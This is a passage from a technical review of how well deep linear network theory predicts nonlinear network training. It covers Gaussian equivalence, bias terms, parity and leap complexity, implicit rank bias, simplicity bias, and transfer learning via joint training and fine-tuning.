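- The numbers of examples, hidden units and inputs grow in fixed proportion.
- The targets depend on one direction of the input.
- The loss is smooth and convex, and training penalises large output weights.
- The activation function is odd, like tanh. (Hu and Lu expect the result to hold more generally, and their ReLU simulations support this.)
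- The hidden weights are random and independent of the training data.

According to *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression* (2023), later work extended the equivalence to networks with several layers of random features. But these networks train only their last layer, so the equivalence is not evidence about whether networks learn modes one at a time. It supports only the narrower claim that linear models can be used to calculate test error.

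More data can break the equivalence. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) shows that a Gaussian model still gives the right errors for squared loss when the number of examples grows as a power of the input dimension d. But that model is no longer linear in the original inputs. When the number of examples is proportional to d², the network can learn quadratic patterns, so the Gaussian features must account for those too.

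Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, found that even this version can fail. They let the numbers of examples and features grow as d² and used targets that depend on only a few input directions. The Gaussian model then predicts the errors incorrectly unless both the training loss and the test loss are squared. If the target depends only on the input's component along a direction u, the fitted prediction contains a multiple of (u·x)² − 1, which has a skewed distribution. Squared loss depends only on means and covariances, which the Gaussian model matches, but other losses also depend on the distribution's shape. They repaired the model by keeping the skewed component and treating only the rest as Gaussian.

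Training the hidden layer breaks a different condition, because the hidden weights then depend on the data. If one hidden unit learns to point along u, the network can fit a quadratic function of u·x with a few output weights instead of thousands, and the nonlinear part no longer looks like noise. Even so, Wen and colleagues cite numerical studies in which Gaussian models were remarkably accurate for features taken from trained networks and for real data. Those studies fit a linear predictor on top of the features, but the features a network learns can be highly nonlinear functions of the input.

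### Do bias terms make training more linear?

The half-speed theorem does not extend to networks with bias terms. A bias term is equivalent to an extra input that always equals 1, so the mirror image of (x, 1), which is (−x, −1), never occurs in the data. Bias terms might therefore make training less linear.

*Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* (2025) compared ReLU and linear networks in the rich regime and found that ReLU learning closely followed linear learning when the networks had bias terms. On nonlinear problems, the match lasted only for the early part of training, when the hidden representations were also linear-like. Bias terms strengthened the simplicity bias, gave features of simple tasks a larger share of the representation, and made early training more linear in image classification.

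These results are empirical, but linear theory suggests a possible mechanism. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) solved the training equations for linear networks with bias terms. Such a network first moves towards the best constant answer, which is the average target output, and its final function has one extra mode.

The extra mode can be very strong. Suppose a dataset has 100 perpendicular inputs of length one, split into ten equal classes, with a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Without bias terms, the input-output correlation matrix has ten modes of strength √10, or about 3.2. A constant input adds a column containing the total of each output, which is 10 for every class, and raises the strength of the strongest mode to 31.8. The network therefore learns the class frequencies long before it can tell the classes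 apart. Nam and colleagues add that a bias term in the last layer is not multiplied by any other weight, so it approaches its target exponentially from the start, without a plateau.

In a ReLU network, if the hidden units' biases increase early in training, many units could stay on for every input. A unit with a bias of 0.5 whose weighted input never falls below −0.4 is always on, so it behaves exactly like a linear unit. Whether this explains the experiments is untested.

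Zhang and colleagues argue that bias terms matter for learning nonlinear tasks. In a ReLU network without them, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, at any depth. No such network can separate points inside a circle around the origin from points outside it, because moving the input directly away from the origin never changes the sign of the output. A ReLU network with bias terms and enough units can approximate any continuous function.

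The two findings are compatible because one concerns the path of early training and the other concerns the functions a network can reach. Bias terms can make a network start out more linear and still let it become nonlinear later, but training does not always use them. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Holzmüller and Steinwart that leaky ReLU networks with bias terms perform linear regression on certain one-dimensional data. The bias terms started at zero and did not move far enough to create useful kinks.

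### Which conditions practical training meets

Of these conditions, practical training is furthest from meeting symmetry. Image datasets do not contain the negative of each photograph with an opposite label, and most class labels have no opposite. Some networks for image denoising, image classification and diffusion omit bias terms, but they are deep, and for deep networks the link to linear training is partly conjecture. Networks also usually start from larger weights than these theories assume.

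Every ReLU network can be written as a gated linear network, but this makes training easier to analyse only if a few gating patterns are enough to describe the network. The evidence that a few are enough comes from small tasks with a clear structure. In those examples the gates stay fixed from the start of training, which may not be true on natural data.

Some datasets meet the proportionality condition of Gaussian equivalence by a simple count. CIFAR-10 has only about 16 training images per input dimension, while a quadratic function of all its inputs has 4.7 million coefficients. But photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, and CIFAR-10 has enough images to estimate the 5,050 coefficients of a quadratic function of 100 important directions. The condition of random hidden weights holds only if the hidden layers are never trained.

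Having bias terms is the condition that ordinary networks meet most often, and the image experiments suggest that bias terms make early training more linear. This matters most for tasks with a linear component that the network can learn first. If a task has no linear signal, as in XOR, learning a linear function first does not bring the network closer to a solution.

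## Tasks and biases that the linear model gets wrong

A deep linear network can learn only what the input-output correlation matrix contains. For some simple rules this matrix is zero, so the linear model predicts that training achieves nothing, even though a nonlinear network can learn the rule.

### Tasks with no linear signal

The smallest such task is the parity of two inputs, where the target is their product. This is the XOR task with the signs of the targets reversed, and the terms of its correlation matrix cancel in the same way:

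| Input | Target | Target times input |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (−1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (1, −1) |
| Sum | | (0, 0) |

The best linear map is therefore zero. If the inputs are scaled to be white, the equation for a mode with ŝ = 0 is τ ds/dt = −2s², and its solution is

s(t) = ε / (1 + 2εt/τ).

Training only shrinks the starting weights, and very slowly. With ε = 0.001, halving the strength takes 500τ.

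With random examples, the matrix is not exactly zero. Suppose the target is the product of two of 100 inputs, and there are 10,000 examples. The matrix's entries, which are the averages of target times input, are then about ±0.01 for every input, relevant or not. A linear map with weights w has a test error of 1 + ‖w‖² on this task, so the test error is lowest before training starts, and fitting these averages raises it from 1 to about 1.01.

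A ReLU network with four hidden units can compute the rule exactly, because

x₁x₂ = ½|x₁ + x₂| − ½|x₁ − x₂|

and each absolute value is the sum of two ReLU units. Gradient training can also find these units. While the network's output is close to zero, the data affect a hidden unit with input weights v only through the function

G(v) = Σ y ReLU(v·x),

where the sum runs over the training examples. Without the ReLU, this would be zero for every v. With it, and with v of length one, G is 0 if v points along (1, 0), 1.41 if v points towards (1, 1), and −1.41 if v points towards (1, −1). Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that in classifiers with small starting weights, the units that grow fastest settle on the directions where G is largest in size. For parity, these are the directions of the four examples, which are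 exactly the four units in the formula. The number of such directions depends on the data and not on the width of the network.

Lampinen and Ganguli assumed a linear teacher, so their theory makes no prediction about parity. Their explanation of fast learning also doesn't apply to parity, because it relies on a few strong modes in the data. Parity has none, so its correlation matrix looks like that of random labels. The same was true of modular addition.

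### Leap complexity

A measure of difficulty for such tasks has to describe how the inputs combine. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) proposed one called the leap. Any function of ±1 inputs is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one product brings in when the products are added one at a time, in the order that makes this number as small as possible.

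Their main conjecture is that a fully connected network learns a function with leap k in about d^(k−1) steps of SGD, or about d steps if k is 1. Here d is the number of inputs, each step uses one fresh example, and the function depends on only a few of the inputs. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the conjecture gives these times:

| Target | New inputs at each stage | Leap | Steps | Steps for d = 100 |
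|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | d | 100 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2, 2 | 2 | d | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1, 3 | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 |

The powers of d come from the size of the gradient at the start of training, when each weight of a random hidden unit is about 1/√d. If the target is a product of k inputs, the gradient for the weight on one of them contains the product of the weights on the other k − 1, so its size is about d^(−(k−1)/2). For k = 4 and d = 100, this is 0.001. The gradient from a single example has noise of order 1, and finding a signal of size g in such noise takes about 1/g² examples, which is d^(k−1) here. In the first target of the table, the weight on x₁ has a gradient of order 1 and grows quickly. As it grows, so does the gradient for x₂, and in this way each input the network learns helps it learn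 the next.

Some of these tasks are equivalent in the linear model. For example, the functions x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂x₃x₄ have the same input-output correlation matrix, since only x₁ contributes to it. A linear network would learn both at the same speed and leave half of the variance unexplained. Their leaps are 1 and 3, so with 100 inputs, the conjecture implies that a nonlinear network would need about 100 steps to learn the first and 10,000 to learn the second.

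The order of learning also differs. A linear network learns the strongest component first. In the conjecture, the power of d depends on which products appear in the target and, apart from a few exceptional cases, not on their coefficients. If the target is x₁ + 10x₂x₃x₄x₅, the product accounts for 99% of the variance, but with enough inputs a nonlinear network still learns x₁ first.

Abbe and colleagues illustrated this with a network of 300 hidden units and 100 inputs. Its target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs, so the successive leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The test error fell in four drops with plateaus between them, and the network learned the four terms in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ training steps.

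They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with smooth activations, Gaussian inputs and a restricted class of targets. The proof trains the layers separately, modifies the gradient steps, and shows saddle-to-saddle learning only when the leaps grow during training. It also assumes that every step uses fresh examples. If training reuses examples, they expect about d^(k/2) examples to be enough for a leap of size k, when k is at least 2.

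A kernel method needs at least on the order of d⁴ examples to learn any target in the table, because every target contains a product of four inputs. A network can therefore learn the first target in about d steps only if its hidden features change. These results fit well with Lampinen and Ganguli's conclusion that the task matters more than the size of the network, since the leap is a property of the target. However, using singular values to measure the task fails here.

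### Which solution training reaches

Many sets of weights, and often many functions, can fit the same training data. Implicit regularisation is the bias towards some of them that comes from the training procedure, without an added penalty. In deep linear networks that start from small weights, this bias is roughly towards low rank.

Cohen and Razin trace this preference to the factor s^(2−2/L) in the learning equation for L balanced layers. Because of this factor, directions that have already grown keep growing while the others barely move.

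Suppose a network has to learn a 2 × 2 matrix from three of its entries, all equal to 1. A single matrix trained from zero leaves the fourth entry at 0, because the error does not depend on it, so the result has rank two. A two-layer network trained from tiny weights first grows a single mode, which has rank one and can fit all three entries only if the fourth is also 1. The network therefore ends close to the matrix with 1 in every position.

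Lampinen and Ganguli's training inputs cover every input direction, so all linear students wide enough to fit the data end at the same map. In their theory, the preference for low-rank maps appears only before the students reach that map, so training has to stop early to benefit from it.

Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, recount that Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2018 that training two-layer linear networks minimises the sum of the singular values. Li and colleagues refuted this in 2020, and the evidence now suggests that training tends to minimise rank instead.

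**A single ReLU neuron.** Gradient flow from zero takes a linear neuron to the smallest-norm weights that fit the data. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) shows that this fails for a ReLU neuron. One of its examples has three training inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. For any positive γ, the neuron fits the data if its first two weights are 5 and −1 and its third is at most 1, because the ReLU then outputs 0 for the last input. The smallest-norm solution has a third weight of 0, but gradient flow from zero gives about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

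The difference arises early in training. The second weight first rises above zero, so the neuron responds to the third input and the error pushes the third weight down. Once the second weight has fallen far enough, the neuron switches off for that input and the third weight stops changing.

The set of perfect solutions is the same for every positive γ, but training ends at a different one for each γ. If training always minimised some function of the weights, that function would have to give all these endpoints the same value. Vardi and Shamir extend the argument to prove that it would have to give every non-zero set of weights the same value, so it could not explain which solution training reaches. The weights that training reaches are still at most twice as long as the shortest ones that fit. With strictly increasing activations such as leaky ReLU and tanh, training a single neuron does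 reach the shortest weights that fit.

For networks with one hidden ReLU neuron and a trainable output weight, a function of the weights can describe only one implicit bias of training, which is balance between the layers. This result doesn't settle whether training favours low rank, because the weight matrices of a network with one hidden unit always have rank at most one.

Timor and colleagues therefore studied ReLU networks with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, trained on two examples. They proved that if the inputs point in different directions, there is always a perfect solution whose first weight matrix has rank one. Its two units point in opposite directions, and each responds to one example. But if the angle between the inputs is between 90° and 180° and the two target vectors are not parallel, gradient flow from small weights never reaches such a solution, so any perfect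 solution it does reach has a first weight matrix of rank two. If training did end at a rank-one solution, each unit would respond to only one example, and in the last phase of training it would have moved only along that example's direction. Two such units that start with small weights end up less than 180° apart, so they cannot point in opposite directions.

The solutions are far from rank one. For inputs about 91° apart, one theorem guarantees a clearly rank-two solution in at least 13% of random starts. In simulations at that angle, 79 of 288 runs fitted the data, and all 79 ended far from rank one. A linear network would also need rank two here, because its outputs for the two examples could not otherwise point in different directions. The ReLU network could fit the data with a lower rank but does not, so the tendency towards the lowest possible rank does not carry over from linear to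 ReLU networks.

**Very deep networks.** Depth can restore the tendency towards low rank under stronger assumptions. Timor and colleagues consider deep ReLU networks with one output that have the smallest total weights among those that fit the data. Suppose a two-layer network can fit the data with weight matrices of size at most 4, where size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Then the largest singular value of a layer in the deep network is, on average over the layers, at least 76% of that layer's size with 10 layers and at least 97% with 100 layers. A layer at 100% would have rank one. For the squared loss, however, nobody has shown that gradient flow reaches the smallest weights, although weight decay pushes towards them.

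The strongest positive result concerns the linear parts of a ReLU network. In *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon*, Le and Jegelka (2022) studied networks with one output and several linear layers after the last ReLU. The final layer is a single row of weights, so its rank is one. The balance law keeps the difference between neighbouring linear layers constant. When the network can separate its training data, the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit, and this constant difference becomes negligible by comparison. The other linear layers therefore also tend to rank one, and neighbouring layers align.

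Le and Jegelka assume that the network has no bias terms and that the signs of the weights eventually stop changing. Their argument does not extend back through the ReLU layers. For a single hidden unit, the balance law between squared incoming and outgoing weights still holds. For a pair of units, it holds only if both are active on the same examples, as they always are in a linear network. Ordinary classifiers end in a single linear layer, so the result is informative only for networks with extra linear layers at the end.

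*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that a balanced linear network with L layers satisfies W₁ᵀW₁ = (JᵀJ)^(1/L), where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix and J is the matrix that the whole network computes. The first layer's weights therefore show which input directions affect the output most. The version proposed for nonlinear networks replaces JᵀJ with its average over the data, where J is now the network's Jacobian at each input. This version can fail with ReLU. For example, two hidden units can compute ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) with W₁ equal to the identity matrix, so W₁ᵀW₁ treats all directions alike. If the inputs are spread evenly over the four quadrants, the average of JᵀJ has rows (½, ¼) and (¼, ½). This matrix is three times as strong along (1, 1) as along (1, −1), so no positive power of it is proportional to the identity.

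### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

Learning simple structure first helps only if that structure is what matters for the task. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built classification tasks where this condition fails. They measured the simplicity of an input feature by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows.

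In one of their datasets, each example has 50 inputs, and every input alone determines the class. The first is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one threshold is enough. The values of each of the other 49 fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so using any one of them takes four thresholds. To find out which inputs a trained network relied on, they shuffled the values of some inputs between examples. Shuffling the first input reduced the network to guessing. Shuffling all 49 banded inputs did not affect its accuracy, even though networks trained without the first input learned to classify perfectly using the bands.

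The result was similar with images. Each picture combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

In these tasks, ignoring the complex inputs doesn't reduce accuracy on new data of the same kind. Shah and colleagues then made the simple input unreliable, so that a classifier using only that input could be right at most 95% of the time. Each of the other inputs, now with seven bands, still determined the class. Networks with one or two hidden layers scored 94.0% to 94.9% on new examples and still ignored the bands. Their training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, which suggests that they memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning to use the bands. Without the unreliable input, they reached 100% on new examples.

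The linear model gets the order of learning right here. If the bands are symmetric about zero, a banded input has no linear correlation with the class, so only the first input carries a linear signal. But in a linear network with white inputs, the modes are independent, so learning one never prevents the network from learning another. In these classifiers, the simple input reduced the error enough to keep the network from using better inputs, which the linear model does not predict.

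Lampinen and Ganguli write in their abstract that deep networks "progressively learn the most important task structure first". Their proof concerns linear teachers, where the strongest structure is also the most important. Shah and colleagues' networks are a counterexample to the general claim but do not affect the proof.

Later work has defined simplicity more precisely and examined what causes the bias towards it. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the early demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a feature. They define features for networks with one hidden layer and show that these networks have the bias too.

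*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it. When an easily extracted but less reliable feature competed with a more reliable one, linear models showed relatively little bias towards the easy one. Adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units created a bias. The bias therefore seems to come from the activation function, so a linear model would underestimate it. One likely reason is that the scale of a feature doesn't affect the predictions of a linear model trained to convergence with squared error, because doubling the feature halves its weight.

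Linear theory can still help explain why some shortcuts are easy to learn. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) starts from linear networks and relates shortcuts to the patterns that a kernel method learns fastest. In its experiments, a shortcut became easier to learn as its correlation with the true label increased. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the network learned one of two shortcut labels faster than the true label and the other more slowly in the early phase. A measure based on learning speed can therefore miss a shortcut that the network learns later.

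Training for longer can make the bias worse. Tsoy and Konstantinov proved that on data with an XOR-like pattern, the features become even simpler in the last phase of training, assuming that a matching network with four hidden units converges as it did in their experiments. Their experiments on pairs of digits and photographs, like those of Shah and colleagues, supported their hypothesis that features from the middle of training are more useful for new tasks than those from the end. Early stopping helps here by preserving features that further training would simplify, whereas in the linear model it helps by keeping out noise. A low test error on the original task would not show when to stop.

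### A network that cannot fit its training data

Failing to fit the training data can also improve generalisation. In *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks*, ReLU networks learned a linear target from noisy examples. With five inputs and 10,000 hidden units, they had about 60,000 weights and could in principle fit thousands of noisy targets exactly. They did so when the training set was small, and their test error was well above that of ordinary least squares. With more than about 3,000 examples, they no longer fit the noise, however long training continued, and their test error was close to that of least squares.

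This happens because the hidden units become less varied. While the weights are tiny, the units change direction much faster than they grow, and gather around a few directions that the data determine. With many examples, those directions lie close to the true linear rule. In the experiments, 91% of the units ended up closely aligned with the least-squares solution with 5,000 examples, compared with 31% with 500. When nearly all its units point along one line, a wide network behaves like a narrow one, so it has too few distinct units to fit the noise.

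Boursier and Flammarion proved that this happens once the number of examples exceeds roughly d³ log d, whatever the width. The proof requires an artificial distribution of inputs and special starting weights, but the experiments used neither. Further experiments with a more complex target, a smooth activation function and the Adam optimiser had similar results.

When a nonlinear network fails to use its capacity and ends at the least-squares solution, the linear model describes it more accurately, because a linear network with more examples than input dimensions ends there too. The linear prediction fails when there are few examples. With perpendicular inputs, as in Lampinen and Ganguli's simulations, the number of directions that can attract the units grows exponentially with the number of examples. Boursier and Flammarion expect wide networks to keep many distinct units in that case, so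 they could fit the noise.

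## Transfer between tasks

In the teacher-student model, a student trained on a single task can't learn a teacher mode below the detection threshold, however good the training. A second task can supply some of the missing signal if it depends on the same input features. Lampinen and Ganguli calculate how much one task helps or harms another.

### Two tasks with the same inputs

Lampinen and Ganguli trained one student on two tasks, A and B, at once. Both tasks use the same inputs and share the student's hidden layer, but each has its own teacher and outputs. The transfer benefit of B for A is the lowest test error on A when training on A alone, minus the lowest test error on A when training on both. A negative benefit means B interferes with A.

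Suppose each teacher has one mode, with strength s̄_A, input direction v_A and output direction u_A for task A, and s̄_B, v_B and u_B for task B. The overlap of the input directions is q = v_A·v_B, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. By the transfer theorem, the benefit of transfer depends only on the two strengths, the noise level and q. If the teachers have several modes, a table of overlaps between their input directions replaces q.

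The output directions drop out because the tasks have separate outputs. Stacking the two teachers gives one matrix, in which task A's output direction is u_A followed by zeros and task B's is zeros followed by u_B. These are perpendicular whatever u_A and u_B are. The squared singular values of the stacked matrix are the eigenvalues of the matrix with rows

(s̄_A², q s̄_A s̄_B) and (q s̄_A s̄_B, s̄_B²),

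which doesn't contain the output directions. The noise favours no direction either, so rotating one task's outputs changes nothing. Reversing the sign of one task's outputs turns q into −q, so only the size of q matters.

If both strengths equal s̄, the stacked matrix has a shared mode of strength s̄√(1 + q), whose input direction is the average of v_A and v_B. It also has a difference mode of strength s̄√(1 − q), which separates the tasks.

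### Two tasks that are too weak alone

If two tasks each have strength 0.8, 100 inputs and 50 outputs, the threshold for each alone is 0.84, so a student trained on either one learns nothing about its teacher. The stacked matrix has 100 outputs, so A = 1 and the threshold rises to 1. The shared mode is detectable if 0.8√(1 + q) exceeds 1, which requires q above about 0.56. The difference mode has strength at most 0.8, so it is never detectable.

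Detecting the shared mode barely reduces test error here. Even at q = 1, the mode has a strength of 1.13 and the best possible test error is 0.95, compared with 1 for a student that has learned nothing. The mode appears in the data at 2.02, just above the noise band's edge at 2, so early stopping could not separate it from the noise. Task A benefits far more when task B has a strong signal. If task B has strength 3 and q = 1, the combined mode has strength 3.10 and appears in the data at 3.43. The lowest error on task A is then about 0.52, ignoring the small error added by the noise modes. Transfer therefore mainly benefits the task with the weaker signal.

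Statisticians study the same problem when they combine noisy datasets. *Stacked SVD or SVD stacked?* (Baharav, Nicol and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold of (A/M)^(1/4) for M equally strong matrices that share an input direction, where A is the ratio for one matrix. For two tasks the threshold is 0.71, which agrees with the calculation above at q = 1. The paper also analyses decomposing each matrix separately and then combining the directions found. This method fails below 0.84, so learning two weak tasks together helps only if the learner combines their data before looking for modes. When the input directions are strongly misaligned, however, separate analysis generally does better.

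### Interference

A student that learns either of two tasks of strength 3 alone has a best test error of 0.158. The table shows the results when one student learns both tasks and each mode is set to its best strength, as in the shrinkage method.

| Overlap q | Shared mode | Difference mode | Best test error on each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.210 |
| 0.5 | 3.67 | 2.12 | 0.206 |
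| 0.8 | 4.02 | 1.34 | 0.188 |
| 0.9 | 4.14 | 0.95 | 0.158 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 0 | 0.108 |

The squared strengths of the two modes always add up to 18, so the shared mode can strengthen only if the difference mode weakens. At q = 0.9, the difference mode is below the threshold of 1, so the student uses one input direction for both tasks, 13° away from the right one for each. This misalignment alone removes 5% of the signal, but the better estimate of the shared mode exactly makes up for the loss.

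Unrelated tasks (q = 0) keep all of their signal but interfere by adding noise. The mode for task A picks up noise from 100 outputs instead of 50, and the mode for task B adds noise to task A's outputs. A mode of strength 0.9 is detectable alone, but not after its task is stacked with one of the same size that contains only noise. Baharav and colleagues derive the best weight for each matrix, which in this case removes the matrix that contains only noise. In training, the equivalent would be to scale down that task's outputs.

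For two equally strong tasks of this size, the formulas give a simple condition for joint training to help:

q > s̄² / (1 + s̄²).

The overlap required for a partner task to help is 0.8 at strength 2, 0.9 at strength 3 and 0.97 at strength 6. Extra training examples raise the signal-to-noise ratio, so a partner task that helps when data are scarce can interfere when they are plentiful. The effect on test error also shrinks as strength increases. At strength 100, the best partner lowers the error by about 0.00005 and an unrelated one raises it by about the same amount.

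### The leaky-ReLU replication

Lampinen and Ganguli repeated the transfer experiment with nonlinear teachers of rank 4, which had 100 inputs, 50 outputs and leaky ReLUs in the hidden and output layers. The students also used leaky ReLUs and had 50 hidden units. Weak tasks again benefited from aligned partner tasks. Tasks of strength 3 benefited from well-aligned partners and did worse with poorly aligned ones, while performance on tasks of strength 100 hardly changed. Weak tasks benefited most from a partner with a moderately higher signal-to-noise ratio, whereas in the linear case partners with high ratios were especially useful.

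Lampinen and Ganguli call the match qualitative. They compare the shapes of the curves but do not test whether the formula predicts the size of the benefit or the overlap at which the benefit changes sign. The setup also favours the linear theory, because the teachers and students had the same kind of architecture and the tasks were built from a few input directions.

### Pretraining in linear networks

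Practitioners more often train on one task first and then adapt the network to another. *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) compares this with training from scratch in deep linear networks with one output. The source task has unlimited data. The target task's correct weights have the same length as the source's but lie at an angle θ to them, so cos θ plays the role of q. D is the number of target examples divided by the number of inputs.

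Training on the source task from small weights leaves the network with a single hidden feature, which points in the source direction. If the hidden layers are then frozen and only the last layer is retrained, the network can learn only the part of the target that lies in this direction. Its test error is about sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the source and target directions. With noiseless data, a network trained from scratch has a test error of 1 − D when D, the ratio of target examples to input dimensions, is below 1. Pretraining with frozen features is therefore better only if D is less than cos²θ. With 500 input dimensions and an angle of 60°, this means fewer than 125 target examples.

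Fine-tuning trains all the layers, starting from the pretrained weights. The network fits the target examples and keeps the source solution in the directions those examples don't cover. Its error is (1 − D) times the squared distance between the source and target weights, which equals (1 − D)(2 − 2cos θ). This beats training from scratch if cos θ is greater than ½, that is, if θ is below 60°. The table gives the errors for D = 0.5, where training from scratch gives 0.50.

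| Angle between tasks | Frozen features | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 75° | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 180° | 0 | 2.00 |

In the last row the target is the negative of the source. Frozen features transfer perfectly because only the last layer has to change, while fine-tuning does very badly because it starts from the wrong answer. How a task uses its features therefore matters unless the task gets its own output weights, as in Lampinen and Ganguli's set-up. Tahir and colleagues conclude that two tasks can have very different input-output distributions and still use the same features, so the distance between their datasets need not predict transfer.

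Noise in the source data makes the condition for fine-tuning to help stricter. If the source has half as many examples as input dimensions and a noise variance of 0.25, cos θ must exceed 0.75, which means θ must be below about 41°. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (Hedges, 2025) derives the same boundary for linear regression with a penalty on moving away from the source weights. In both analyses, the amount of target data does not affect the boundary as long as there are fewer target examples than input dimensions.

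Hedges also found that the best source model for transfer is usually not the best one for the source task. At 60°, the best starting point for the target is the source weights shrunk by half. With D = 0.5, this gives an error of 0.375, compared with 0.50 for both ordinary fine-tuning and training from scratch. In experiments with nonlinear networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of newsgroup messages, transfer also worked best when the source model was more strongly regularised than was best for the source task.

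### Pretraining in nonlinear networks

Tahir and colleagues tested the frozen-feature result in ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units. They made the source teacher by deleting some of the target teacher's 100 hidden units. After pretraining, the student's features closely matched those of the source teacher. The part of the target that those features could not express set a floor on the test error, as sin²θ does in the linear case. As predicted, training from scratch overtook pretraining roughly where its error fell below this floor, and the prediction became more accurate with more target data. The prediction used a curve fitted to the measured errors of the networks trained from scratch, so it did not come from linear theory alone. The test did not cover fine-tuning.

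The linear results depend heavily on how far the features change during pretraining. Ingrosso, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit*, studied networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. Transfer gave almost no gain when the layer had about ten times as many units as there were source examples, because such a network is close to the lazy regime and has no learned features to transfer. In narrower networks, freezing the features helped when the tasks shared most of their features. When the tasks shared only half, freezing was no better than training from scratch, but mild fine-tuning gave a slight gain.

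Feature learning during pretraining can also be too strong. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) showed in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* that very strong feature learning leaves only the source direction, as in Tahir and colleagues' linear networks. Somewhat weaker feature learning amplifies the source direction but keeps the others. In that case, for an angle of 60° and D = 0.5, retraining the output weights gives an error as low as 0.375, compared with 0.75 when only the source direction is left. An intermediate degree of feature learning also removed the harm from pretraining in Tahir and colleagues' ReLU experiments.

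On CIFAR-10, Lauditi and colleagues pretrained a two-layer ReLU network on 10,000 images from two classes, then trained it on 200 images from two other classes. Pretraining lowered the test error at every strength of feature learning they tried. The advantage shrank as they added target data, and a small source dataset could make pretraining harmful. Both effects match the linear theory's prediction that weak tasks gain the most and that noise from the other task increases error, which is the prediction that holds best in nonlinear networks.

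The claim that only the input features matter has more mixed support. Lauditi and colleagues pretrained a ReLU network on a linear function of one input direction and then trained it on the square of that function. Pretraining helped, although a squared function has no linear signal and a linear network could not learn it. Pretraining on a fifth-degree polynomial did not help with a second-degree one, even though their directions had an overlap of 0.8. The researchers attribute this to the network having learned features for rapid variation that the simpler task did not need. A linear network has no such features, so q cannot account for them.

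### Joint training and fine-tuning compared

In nonlinear networks, joint training, which the transfer theorem describes, can behave quite differently from pretraining. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, trained ReLU students on two tasks whose features had an overlap of 0.9. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning did better than training on the main task alone, while joint training did so only when there were few examples. They attribute this to jointly trained ReLU networks representing similar features with entirely separate units. When the features were identical, joint training did better than pretraining and fine-tuning with few examples.

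The linear theory also predicts that joint training at an overlap of 0.9 helps only when data are scarce, because the overlap needed for a benefit rises with the signal-to-noise ratio. The experimental result therefore matches the theory's prediction but seems to have a different cause.

In nonlinear networks the benefit of transfer also depends on the architecture, whereas in Lampinen and Ganguli's theory it depends only on the tasks. Lippl and Lindsey used two CIFAR-100 categories as the main task and the other 98 as the auxiliary task. Training on the two tasks together and pretraining with fine-tuning both improved an 18-layer ResNet, but only the second clearly improved a vision transformer, which processes images with attention. Multiplying the pretrained weights by a factor below 1 before fine-tuning helped the ResNet and harmed the transformer.

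More recent theory of fine-tuning studies the effect of the starting weights. Anguita (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, solved linear networks in which each input has its own chain of weights, and found four regimes that depend on the scale of each layer's initial weights. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let the network both reuse and refine its features, which helps when the new task needs only some of them. For ReLU networks, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) studies a target that combines ten pretrained features with a new one. In its experiments, ordinary fine-tuning distorted the old features. Training different weights at different speeds, or penalising movement away from the pretrained weights, recovered the new feature with little distortion.

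### Choosing a partner task

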